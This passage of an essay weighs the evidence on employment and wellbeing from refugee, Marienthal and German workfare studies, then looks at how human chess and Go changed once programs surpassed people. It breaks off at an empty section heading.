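The published figures on unpaid work seem to conflict because they are percentages of different groups. Of all the workers, 97 percent wanted the extra week, and 73 percent of those, or about 70 percent of all workers, would do it unpaid. The researchers offered those willing to work unpaid a small fee to answer a short survey instead. When the fee was 200 taka (about $2.50, roughly the average participant's savings), 78 percent of them, or 55 percent of all workers, still preferred the unpaid job.

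The same paper's introduction and Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps* both give 69 and 77 percent for these two steps. The 77 percent is a share of the 69 percent, so by these figures 53 percent of workers would give up 200 taka to work for free.

Hussam and colleagues write in the journal article's abstract that 66 percent of the workers would forgo cash payments to go on working for free. That wording describes the people who turned down the 200 taka, but the number is closer to the share who would work unpaid. The same figure appears in their 2021 draft, so it may be left over from an earlier calculation. The detailed figures, which are a better guide, show that about seven in ten would work for no pay and a little over half would also give up money to do so.

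These answers came from people with almost nothing else to do, and the researchers warn against extending the results to other settings. They also think minimum wages may matter even more where people are this willing to work unpaid.

### What the refugees got from the job

The best clue to why the job helped is how workers saw their place in the family. The researchers asked people to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family, who counted as a ten. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than the cash group. The job raised men's rankings and cash seems to have lowered them, which the researchers connect with men's traditional role as breadwinners. Women ranked themselves slightly higher with either the job or cash. The job's advantage over cash was clear for men and uncertain for women, but this difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

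Being an employee in name alone does not seem to explain the gains, because reported wellbeing was about 0.10 standard deviations lower for each extra day since a person had last worked.

The workers showed little sign of several of Jahoda's latent benefits. They had about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, and the increase came on their days off. Some received a calendar showing all their working days in advance, while the rest learned their schedule week by week, and the calendar made no difference. People who had been most idle beforehand did not gain more than others. The workers' view of their standing in the community rose a little, but the increase nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for their standing in the family. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence of benefits from either the social side of the job or its purpose.

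The tallying experiment cannot show what happens when people think their work is unnecessary, because the researchers told every worker that accurate data would help aid organisations understand how refugees spent their days and provide better services. How people rank themselves in the community is also a rough measure of whether they feel useful. Chandler and Kapelner did vary the explanation in their experiment, and people who heard that they were helping cancer researchers did more work for less money.

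The workers knew they had got the job through a lottery, so they are unlikely to have thought that the aid organisations needed them in particular. Hussam and colleagues also point out that the refugees could have organised a similar activity for themselves but had not. They infer that working for an employer gives a task value it would otherwise lack.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The scheme ran until March 2024. People had to attend an information event and about eight weeks of preparatory training. They could turn the job down and keep their benefits, but everyone who was offered one after the training took it.

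Of the 112 people eligible, 80 found work. Forty-five joined a new social enterprise, 22 went to ordinary employers who received a wage subsidy, and 13 found ordinary jobs without one. The pay was at least the minimum in the collective agreement for their occupation, around 1,500 euros a month in 2020.

Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the scheme, evaluated it in three ways. They sorted the 62 people eligible at the start into pairs similar in age, education, health and other features, and drew lots to decide which person in each pair would begin four months earlier. They also compared the town's unemployment with a weighted average for similar towns. In three of those towns, they interviewed long-term unemployed people, who could not join the scheme.

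In February 2021 the early group had started work and the late group was only beginning its training. Both answered questions based on Jahoda's list, plus one about money. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Early group | Late group | Gap | Chance of such a gap if the scheme had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 3% |
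| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 17% |

Kasy and Lehner's conclusion lists large positive effects on all five latent benefits, but each group had only about twenty people, so the gaps in contact, purpose and time structure could well be chance. The combined score rose by 0.11, which is highly unlikely to be chance, but nearly a third of that rise came from the question about money. The early group also scored higher on general wellbeing, though not clearly better on anxiety or depression. People had been employed for only about half of the days since the scheme began, so the effect of having a job may be about twice as large as these gaps.

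The gains were still present a year later, when both groups were in the scheme. Participants scored 0.65 on the combined measure, compared with 0.52 for the long-term unemployed in the other towns. They also rated their social status higher, at 0.61 against 0.47. Even before its jobs began, the late group rated its status higher than people in the other towns did. Knowing a job was coming may have been enough to change how they saw themselves. But the comparison with the other towns is less reliable than the lottery comparison, because only about a third of the people approached in those towns answered the survey, compared with three quarters in Gramatneusiedl.

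Unlike the refugees, the participants had about 390 euros a month more than the people they were compared with. Kasy and Lehner think this is too little to explain the effects, and cite studies in which cash payments did little for wellbeing. But their study had no group that received the same income without the job.

From its start until the end of 2022, the scheme cost the authorities 388 euros a month more per person than leaving people unemployed, about as much as the participants gained in income. The extra cost shrank over time because more participants moved into unsubsidized jobs. Long-term unemployment in the area fell below 1 percent of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment did not rise, so the new jobs do not seem to have displaced others.

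### What the participants did and said

The social enterprise repaired furniture, tended public gardens, renovated buildings and made clothes. Participants could propose projects, and staff fitted the work to their health, their hours and their former occupations. Participants planted a vegetable garden where anyone can pick for free. Two of them looked after the animals, house and garden of an association that offers animal therapy to children, which allowed the association to take more children.

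Werner V., 60, had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years. He had several degrees, and employers found him too old, too expensive and overqualified. In the scheme he documented the history of Marienthal with the local museum, and he called the job extremely valuable. Michaela P. had worked in a canteen before she lost her job. She was doing office work at a funeral parlour when her employer noticed that she could paint, and she now paints urns there as a permanent employee. Johann G., 65, had spent 38 years at a local chemical company that closed. He renovated buildings in the scheme before getting a job at a recycling firm.

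These are the scheme's success stories, and people who were disappointed may have said less to its evaluators. Two sociologists from the University of Vienna, Quinz and Flecker, interviewed participants separately and found more varied attitudes. Some had given up hope of stable work, often because of poor health, and were grateful. Others treated the job as a way to improve their skills and leave. A third group expected never to work elsewhere and saw the job as a chance to do something fulfilling before retirement. Quinz and Flecker concluded that the benefits depended on offering purposeful work that suited each person's health and circumstances.

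### Work as a condition of benefits

Workfare makes welfare payments conditional on work, often work that officials have created for this purpose. The best-known version in Germany is the "one-euro job", in which welfare recipients keep their benefits and receive an allowance of one to two euros an hour. The employment office can assign people to these jobs, and anyone who refuses without a good reason can lose some or all of their benefits. Assignments lasted 4.4 months on average. Hohmeyer and Wolff (2018) explain in *Of carrots and sticks* that officials can also use these jobs to test whether someone is willing to work.

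Economic models usually assume that workfare is deliberately unpleasant, so that people will look harder for other work. Knabe, Schöb and Weimann (2015), in *The Subjective Well-Being of Workfare Participants*, tested whether participants disliked it. In 2008 they interviewed 1,055 people in and around Berlin and Magdeburg, roughly a third of them in workfare (one-euro jobs), a third in full-time work and a third long-term unemployed. Each person went through the previous day activity by activity and rated how happy, relaxed, stressed or frustrated they had felt. Their mood score was the average of the good feelings minus the average of the bad ones, weighted by how long each activity took. The interviewers asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 only afterwards, so that the question would not influence people's accounts of their day.

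| | Unemployed | One-euro job | Regular job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 4.58 | 5.50 | 7.12 |
| Mood over the whole day | 4.24 | 5.18 | 4.22 |
| Mood while working | – | 4.84 | 2.72 |

People in one-euro jobs had better days than anyone else, including employees, who earned far more. They worked fewer hours than employees, but their mood was better mainly because they enjoyed the same activities more, both at work and in their free time. They were still much less satisfied with their lives as a whole than employees were. The gap was 1.6 points, or about 0.6 when comparing people with similar income, health and education. Knabe and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap reflects lost status, or the feeling of falling short of what society expects.

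Some of the difference in mood may come from who ends up in these jobs. The interviewers approached participants at their workplaces, so they missed people who had refused or quit. Many people who dread workfare find other work between the announcement and the start, so those who remain are likely to mind it less.

*Do Job Creation Schemes Improve the Social Integration and Well-Being* (Ivanov, Pfeiffer and Pohlan, 2019) cites other research on the German schemes that is less favourable. Wulfgramm used surveys that follow the same people over time, which deals with part of the selection problem, and found only weak evidence that one-euro jobs raise life satisfaction. Gundert and Hohendanner found no general improvement in sense of belonging. Huber and colleagues found slightly worse mental health among people in German welfare-to-work programmes. In Sweden, by contrast, Korpi found that labour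 market programmes improved the wellbeing of young people in the 1980s.

Ivanov and colleagues studied a German scheme with a different design, which ran from 2015 to 2018. It was voluntary and meant for people who had been on welfare for at least four years and had health problems or young children. Participants got an ordinary employment contract for up to three years, with holidays and pension rights, and at least the minimum wage for around 28 hours a week. They did jobs such as social work, gardening and repairs, mostly for public bodies and charities.

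The researchers matched 2,529 participants with similar people outside the scheme. After about seven months, participants' life satisfaction was 0.57 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, their mental health 0.31 higher and their sense of belonging to society 0.34 higher. Their rating of their own place in society, from bottom to top, was only 0.18 higher. By about 29 months, the gap in life satisfaction had narrowed to 0.38. More of the comparison group had found jobs by then, while satisfaction among participants who stayed in the scheme had not fallen.

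### Choice, pay, results and respect

Comparing the two German schemes suggests that a voluntary job with a normal contract helps more than a one-euro job. The later scheme's gain of 0.57 standard deviations is about 1.4 points on the 0 to 10 scale, while Knabe and colleagues estimated a gain of about 0.8 points from a one-euro job after allowing for differences between people. But the later scheme also lasted longer, offered coaching, and enrolled people who had been out of work for years and may have had more to gain. None of these studies varied one feature while holding the others fixed.

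Knabe and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of choice by comparing volunteers with 35 people they counted as forced into their one-euro jobs. These 35 had not applied for the job and said they had taken it for fear of losing benefits. Relative to the unemployed, they were at least as satisfied with life as the volunteers, though their mood had improved less clearly. The forced group is too small for either difference from the volunteers to be reliable. The count of 35 also does not quite match the survey's other figures, because only 22 participants in the whole survey gave fear of cuts as their reason. Of the 341 people in one-euro jobs, 277 had actively tried to get theirs. The study is therefore mostly evidence about compulsory schemes that people joined willingly, and provides little evidence about compulsion itself.

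The effect of normal pay is easier to separate from the effects of a job's other features. The job helped the refugees more than the same money without work did, so the benefit cannot have come from cash alone. Participants in Ivanov and colleagues' scheme gained less than the minimum wage suggests, because the state deducted most of their earnings from their welfare payments. They ended up with about 280 euros a month extra, compared with 186 euros for people in one-euro jobs in 2008. If the contract helped, it was probably because it made them employees like any others. However, their small gain in social status shows that it did not make them feel equal to others.

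A visible result may make work more meaningful, but people seem able to benefit from work without one. Ariely and colleagues' students lost interest when an experimenter took their Lego figures apart. Participants in Marienthal could see the garden and the repaired furniture, and 92 percent of Ivanov and colleagues' participants found their work meaningful, though the increase in collective purpose in Marienthal was small and uncertain. The refugees gained a great deal from putting tally sheets in a locked box, without ever seeing a finished product. Perhaps it is enough to believe that somebody will use the result.

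The evidence for respect is more consistent. Social recognition rose more than any other latent benefit in Marienthal, and the refugees felt more valuable to their families. Wulfgramm found that workfare helped people less if they found their job degrading. This fits the survey by Soffia and colleagues, in which a boss's respect had the strongest link to feeling useful. The importance of respect would also help explain why the same cleaning job could raise one person's spirits and humiliate another, depending on whether the office had presented it as an opportunity or as a test of willingness to work.

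### Knowing that the job exists for your sake

The participants in Marienthal must have known that the scheme did not reflect ordinary demand for their labour, because the employment service had announced it as a job guarantee and many of them had spent years learning that employers did not want them. They took the jobs anyway and were still benefiting a year later. So people can gain from a job even when they know it exists partly for their sake.

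Hetschko, Schoeb and Wolf (2020) argue that people's sense of who they are can depend on two norms, that they should work and that they should live by their own efforts. A subsidised job satisfies only the first, so it may not fully make up for having been unemployed. The interviews by Knabe and colleagues fit this idea. People in one-euro jobs enjoyed what they did from hour to hour, but they rated their lives lower than employees did, a judgement that involves comparing oneself with others. Their lower income explains part of the gap, though, and the interviewers did not ask them directly whether the subsidy bothered them.

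Unlike the translator, people in these jobs have reason to think their work would not be done without them. German law allows a one-euro job only if the work is in the public interest and additional, meaning that it should not replace work that someone would do anyway. A job that meets this rule may not be very useful, but whatever use it has depends on the worker. If Werner V. had not documented the history of Marienthal, it would probably have stayed undocumented. The translator's work is far more useful to the defendant than that archive is to most residents, but he would get a translated ruling without her.

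AI could make such additional work harder to find. A museum could have an AI model catalogue much of its archive for very little money, and if participants knew this, they would be in the translator's position after all. Officials could still offer work with gardens, animals and elderly neighbours, which is harder to give to an AI model.

The translator's job has begun to resemble a created one, now that her main client keeps her on without needing her. But nearly everyone in these studies was unemployed before taking a created job, and the researchers measured their gains against people who were still out of work. After thirty years of being needed, she might well experience the same arrangement as a loss.

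## Chess after computers became stronger than people

Unlike the people in the job schemes, serious chess players have known for about twenty years that an ordinary computer can beat them at the skill they have spent years acquiring.

### From Deep Blue to Stockfish

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. He later wrote that the score surprised few people, although he had to trick one of the machines into taking a piece it should have left alone. As world champion, he beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match.

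Deep Blue was a specialised machine, and for some years the best players could still hold their own against programs anybody could buy. Vladimir Kramnik, the next champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. He lost to it in 2006, and nobody has staged a major match of this kind since. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against the free engine Stockfish. He had help from an older engine in two games and started a pawn ahead in the other two, but lost both halves of the match.

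In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network of their own in 2020. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18 in the developers' tests.

### How large the gap is

Chess players measure their strength with the Elo system. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated S should score on average

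1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score an average of 0.76 per game. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls according to how far the result was above or below the prediction.

Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804 points, his lowest rating since 2010 according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). In November, the volunteers at CCRL, who test chess engines by playing them against one another, rated Stockfish at about 3650. The gap of about 846 points gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(846/400)), or about 0.0076 per game, which is equivalent to drawing one game in 66 and losing the rest.

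An engine's rating depends heavily on the list, because ratings only have meaning among players who have competed against each other. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 very different ratings in two variants that shuffle the starting pieces. Swedish testers calibrated their list against human opponents in 2000, so in principle it is a better guide to how engines compare with people, though it is older. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) puts Stockfish 15 at 3574.

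| Engine and list | Rating | Gap to Carlsen | One draw for Carlsen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15, Swedish list, 2022 | 3574 | 770 | 43 games |
| Stockfish, CCRL standard chess, 2026 | 3650 | 846 | 66 games |
| Stockfish 18, CCRL Chess324, 2026 | 3829 | 1025 | 183 games |
| Stockfish 18, CCRL Fischer random, 2026 | 4093 | 1289 | 835 games |

The formula may also overestimate the stronger player's score. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) finds that players rated 200 points above their opponents scored between 0.68 and 0.72 per game before the pandemic, less than the formula predicts. Nobody has checked the formula against games between people 800 points apart, so Carlsen might get a few more draws than the table suggests.

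In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 would play as well as the human champion with a thousandth of his time, or about five seconds to his hour and a half. The program has improved a great deal since then.

### What happened to human chess

Kasparov kept the top place in the rankings until he retired in 2005, whereas the Go champion Lee Sedol gave up professional play three years after losing to a program. Children also kept taking up chess. ChessBase reported in August 2026 that the highest-rated player under twenty was Yagiz Kaan Erdogmus, a fifteen-year-old from Turkey. Gukesh Dommaraju, then world champion, and Javokhir Sindarov, his challenger (FIDE, 2026), were babies when Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz, and all three took up the game after computers had become stronger than people.

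The big growth in chess came late and online. From March to August 2020 people watched about 41 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch, four times as much as in the previous six months. In October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy, and 62 million households watched at least some of it within four weeks. Chess.com, the largest site for playing chess, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts must belong to people who tried a few games and left.

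By 2020, engines had been stronger than any human for well over a decade, so their strength cannot explain why the chess boom started then. Lockdowns and streaming came before the Netflix series, and the Twitch audience for chess had already quadrupled when the series appeared. The effects of lockdowns and streaming are hard to separate, because people stuck at home found streamers such as Nakamura already broadcasting. Engines probably helped a little, since broadcasts show an engine's evaluation beside the board, which lets beginners see who is winning. The boom is good evidence that stronger machines do not put newcomers off, but it gives little reason to think they attract them.

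Tournament chess may have declined. Ben-Moshe and Genesove collected 3.9 million classical games (at least 90 minutes for the first 40 moves) from a large database of results. Their totals average about 48,000 games a month in the five years before the pandemic and 30,000 a month between September 2021 and November 2023. They left out team and league games, and the database may have covered some years better than others, so this is only a hint that the online boom did not lead to more tournament play.

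Prize money at the top has not grown either. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. Gukesh and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, which is worth roughly a third as much after inflation. Deep Blue was not necessarily the cause, because the Cold War had helped to sell the earlier matches and it ended between the two.

### What engines did to strength and style

Before a tournament, professionals use engines to look for opening moves that an opponent will not expect. Afterwards, like amateurs, they run their games through an engine to find their mistakes. Until 2020 a strong player could reasonably doubt an engine's judgement, especially in blocked positions where nothing happens for a long time. According to Ben-Moshe and Genesove, the neural network in Stockfish 12 removed almost all of that doubt, and players went from questioning the engine's choices to trying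 to understand them.

Draws are more common among stronger players, so a rising draw rate can indicate stronger play. The share of classical games that ended in a draw rose from about 24 percent before the pandemic to about 28 percent after it. The increase was still about four percentage points when the same two players met before and after, with the same player having White. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew as often as players rated 2144 before it, and players rated 1700 drew as often as players rated 1906.

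Yet ratings hardly moved. Elo ratings depend only on results against other rated players, so if everyone improves equally, nobody's rating rises. A club player who spent the lockdown studying with Stockfish may now play far better than in 2019 and still lose to the same people. In translation, by contrast, if every translator had a better tool, every client would at least get a better text.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove could not see who used an engine, and the pandemic changed other things at the same time. The draw rate was still high in late 2023, which suggests that the change was not a temporary loss of form. But players who became permanently more cautious would also draw more often, without being any stronger.

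The evidence on playing style comes from stronger players. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports anecdotally that leading players had begun to push the pawn at the edge of the board more often, as AlphaZero did. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta's finding that professionals changed their style after AlphaZero's games appeared. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) reports that elite players' moves now lose less value, as judged by an engine, than they used to, so these players arguably play more like engines.

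Some players worry that this makes everyone play alike. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 70 percent of respondents thought personal style would lose its meaning if somebody solved chess completely, but all of them thought surprise would still matter between people. Organisers have also turned to Fischer random chess, which promoters now call Freestyle Chess. It varies the starting position of the back-row pieces, so memorised openings are of little use. Carlsen won a five-event Freestyle tour in 2025 and the FIDE Freestyle world championship in February 2026.

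### Teams of people and engines

Kasparov responded to his defeat by proposing that people and computers play together. In June 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each could consult an engine. The match ended 3–3, whereas a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The engines removed much of his advantage because both men could now calculate equally well.

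From 2005 to 2008, a sponsor in Abu Dhabi paid for eight online tournaments in which teams could use any help they liked, including computers. Players called these teams centaurs and the format freestyle chess, a name that promoters of Fischer random chess adopted much later. Two American amateurs won the first tournament ahead of grandmasters, apparently because they were better at using their computers.

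In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but they came out slightly behind the engines when he ranked them by average size of error. So the teams were probably better than most engines playing alone, but Regan's figures do not support the larger claims that people made for them.

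The economist Tyler Cowen's *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) describes how people helped the chess engines they partnered with. Engines of that period had recognisable weaknesses, so a person could notice when two programs disagreed, make them search deeper, and know which one to trust in an endgame. People could also stop a program from wasting time on an obvious move, or steer the opponent's program into an opening it played badly.

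These advantages shrank as the programs improved. The programs seriously disagreed less often, and once none had an obvious weakness, people could not tell which to believe. Players in the forum discussion that Cowen drew on thought that by 2013 a person might add nothing at ninety minutes a game, and that hurried corrections could do harm. They still saw a benefit at a day per move. In a 2017 tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. For games of normal length, the advantage seems to have disappeared sometime between 2008 and 2017.

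Cowen called the end point "zero marginal product", meaning that the person no longer improves the result. He imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans, adds value for thirteen years, and then adds none. The same could happen to the translators who now correct machine drafts. After AlphaZero, Cowen raised the possibility in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) that people could become useful again if several such programs disagreed.

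Human help lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Its international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won the world title, believes that people still plan better than programs do. He describes spending 38 moves to make one opponent advance a single pawn, though the game was still a draw. A commenter in *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* points out that Edwards won only two games in the title final, one because the opponent entered the wrong move and the other because the opponent dropped out. Every other game was drawn, which leaves very little room for a human contribution to show.

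The freestyle tournaments never became popular. The Abu Dhabi series gave out 132,000 euros in prizes over four years, while the whole prize fund in 2017 was $20,000. People had described centaurs, teams of a human and a computer, as the future of chess. But the human role depended on improving the machine's moves, and it faded when people could no longer do that, while chess that bans computer help lasted.

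### Keeping the moves human

FIDE forbids players to take advice from anyone or anything during a game, and a player who brings a phone into the hall can forfeit the game for that alone. The playing sites Chess.com and Lichess also forbid engines, even in games that last for days. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) deals with players who cheat by consulting an engine only now and then. Investigators use statistics as well as metal detectors. Regan, who also works on cheating cases, compares how often a player's moves match an engine's with how often that would be expected at the player's rating. The economist and chess grandmaster Kenneth Rogoff said in ChessBase's *Grandmasters and Global Growth* that only a machine can reliably recognise another machine's moves.

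The best-known cheating dispute began in September 2022, when Carlsen lost to the nineteen-year-old American Hans Niemann in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted cheating online at twelve and at sixteen but denied ever cheating at the board. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted. Chess.com then published a report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but found no direct proof that he had cheated at the board. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, and they settled in August 2023. FIDE fined Carlsen 10,000 euros that December for withdrawing without a valid reason.

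In the quarrel over Hans Niemann's alleged cheating, spectators cared whether he had found his moves himself, even though any phone in the building could have shown them better ones. Chess can enforce a rule against computer help because nearly everyone who plays or watches wants one. A court that needs a ruling translated into French has no similar reason to stop its translator from using a machine.

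### Why people still play, and who gets paid

Stronger engines do not change who wins a chess game between two people. Organisers and websites use ratings to match players of about equal strength, so a player can feel competent by beating someone at their own level, as most people did before 1997.

According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), chess engines became less fun and less instructive to play against as they got stronger, so websites deliberately weakened them. A weakened engine may win as often as an average player, but it does not necessarily play the moves a person would.

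Spectators still seem to follow human players. The New Atlantis noted that during the 2018 title match in London, the chess world was watching Carlsen while much stronger programs played each other in a continuous series of online tournaments. The engines' games were better by any technical standard, but neither player had anything at stake.

Chess was never work for most of the people who play it, so Deep Blue could not take away a feeling of being needed. The only person who depends on a club player is the opponent, who wants someone to play against, and stronger engines do not change that. Chess is therefore good evidence that people can enjoy using a skill that a machine has surpassed, but much weaker evidence about whether translators can still feel needed.

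Professionals are a closer comparison, but there are few of them and nobody publishes a reliable count. Lichess' *How To Become A Grandmaster In Chess* put the number of grandmasters at more than 2,000 in 2022, and estimated that fewer than one in a thousand people who have ever played a FIDE event earn the title. Even grandmasters are not guaranteed a living. Dot Esports reports that more than 75 of them entered the 2017 European Rapid Championship, where first prize was 4,000 euros and taking part cost about 500. *Making Money in Chess* says that fees of $5,000 to $20,000 from clubs are probably the main income of grandmasters below the elite. The American grandmaster Ben Finegold, quoted by Chess Daily News, remembered last rounds he had to win to eat.

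Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide make a living from playing chess alone, a guess that fits these accounts. Many more combine playing with coaching or streaming. Playing chess was a hard way to make a living long before engines, and when Rogoff asked whether computers had put chess players out of work, he answered "not yet". Players' income comes from sponsors, clubs and audiences who pay for a contest between people.

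Analysis is the part of chess work most like translation, because customers want the right answer and don't care who finds it. Amateurs who wanted to know where a game went wrong once needed a strong player to explain it, but they can now get a more accurate answer from Stockfish for free. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds, however, that an engine's evaluation often has limited practical value to people, since a position may be winning only for someone who can find a long series of exact moves. Coaches can therefore still sell advice about which of two good moves a pupil will be able to follow up.

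## Go after AlphaGo

Chess players had about a decade to get used to losing to computers, while professional Go players had little more than a year. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. The game has far more possible positions than chess. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that many experts thought a computer victory was still a decade away when his company, DeepMind, achieved it.

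### From AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo on 30 million moves by strong players and then had it play against itself. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the most successful Go players in history. Lee had agreed to the match because it sounded like fun, and he had not considered that he might lose. More than 200 million people watched AlphaGo win four games to one. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing its most famous move at 1 in 10,000.

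In 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, three games to none. He wept afterwards. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned from only the rules, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. Programmers also released strong programs that anyone could download, and professionals now train with one called KataGo.

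According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the formula used in chess, the best human would win about one game in 1,600, though the program's rating comes from games against other programs. Professionals who want a real contest now start with two stones already on the board, a handicap worth about 18 points of territory. Even with this handicap, the program FineArt wins around 90 percent of its casual games against professionals, according to an interview published by the game designer Frank Lantz.

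In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played KataGo for prize money with this handicap. He had five hours per game, and KataGo had twenty seconds per move. Phoenix News reported that he lost the first game and won the other two, though many in the Go world had thought that winning even one would be a success.

### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee retired from professional play in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", a widely repeated remark (CNN, 2019). But he had other reasons too. Gizmodo mentions his dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which regulates professional Go (baduk) in South Korea. Futurism adds that he had left the Korean league over how it handled money, and that his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues.

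In later interviews, Lee Se-dol has talked mostly about AI. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy Go, in an interview The Star reprinted as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). He had learned the game as an art that expressed a player's personality. In Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he compares learning it from AI to studying with the answer sheet open. In The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he asks what role a professional has in a game with a predetermined answer.

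He was most specific in an August 2026 interview with the Korean newspaper Financial News. He had wanted to develop the technique of Go, show other players the way forward and inspire them. Once he had to understand and follow AI, he could no longer do that, and being a professional lost its meaning for him.

In 2019 he complained about losing rank, a loss chess players have coped with by comparing themselves only with other people. His 2026 complaint is about his contribution to the game. Other players wanted new ideas about how to play, and he supplied some of them. If programs find better ideas first, Go would develop just as well without him. His case is closer to the translator's than a club chess player's is, because other people wanted what he produced and a machine now produces it better.

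Since then, Lee has written books, designed board games, taught at a university and founded a children's Go academy with about a dozen branches. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes his new television series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he washes the windows of tall buildings and delivers yogurt drinks, jobs that AI cannot yet do. He told Financial News that he is still looking for his main occupation, and joked that he was the first person to lose a job to AI. He would still play AlphaGo if he could go back, because he considers it an honour to have been the first.

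He can also be positive about the technology. In *8 years later*, an essay for Google's blog, Lee (2024) wrote that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new ideas. At an event in March 2026, he asked an AI agent to write a Go program, which took about twenty minutes, and he judged the result stronger than AlphaGo. Kim, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, quotes him as saying there that people were entering an era of collaboration with AI, which could make Go easier to learn. Google owns DeepMind, and an AI company hosted the 2026 event, so he may have been a little more positive than usual on both occasions.

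### How researchers measured human play

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first sixty moves of each game, because players seem to learn from AI mostly in the early part. The moves therefore come from a little under 100,000 games.

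For each human move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The quality of the human move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 52 percent of the time and the professional's 49 percent, the professional's move scores 97.

They also measured how early each game departed from all earlier games on record. If a game's first nine moves had been played in the same order before, but never followed by its tenth, then the tenth is the novel move and the game's novelty score is 60 minus 10, or 50. The score tends to fall over time because, as the record grows, games take longer to reach a sequence that nobody has played.

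Quality had hardly changed for 66 years. It rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and strong programs became available. Novelty also jumped. Shin and colleagues compared the novel move in each game with all the other moves, allowing for who was playing and how far into the game the move came. Setting the quality of the other moves before AI to zero, their estimates give the following, in percentage points:

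| | Other moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After strong programs | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before AI, novel moves were usually worse than other moves. Afterwards they were almost as good, because they had improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

A player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move could raise the chance of winning by about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved. But that assumes KataGo finishes the game for both sides. Two human players will make larger mistakes later, so a small early lead is worth much less to them. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who trains with AI, interprets the same data as evidence of a minimal effect on human performance.

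Players seem to have learned something about how to judge a position, rather than just memorising the program's moves. When Shin and colleagues dropped the 40 percent or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Moves that answered an opponent's departure from the program's line had improved as well.

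### Who improved most

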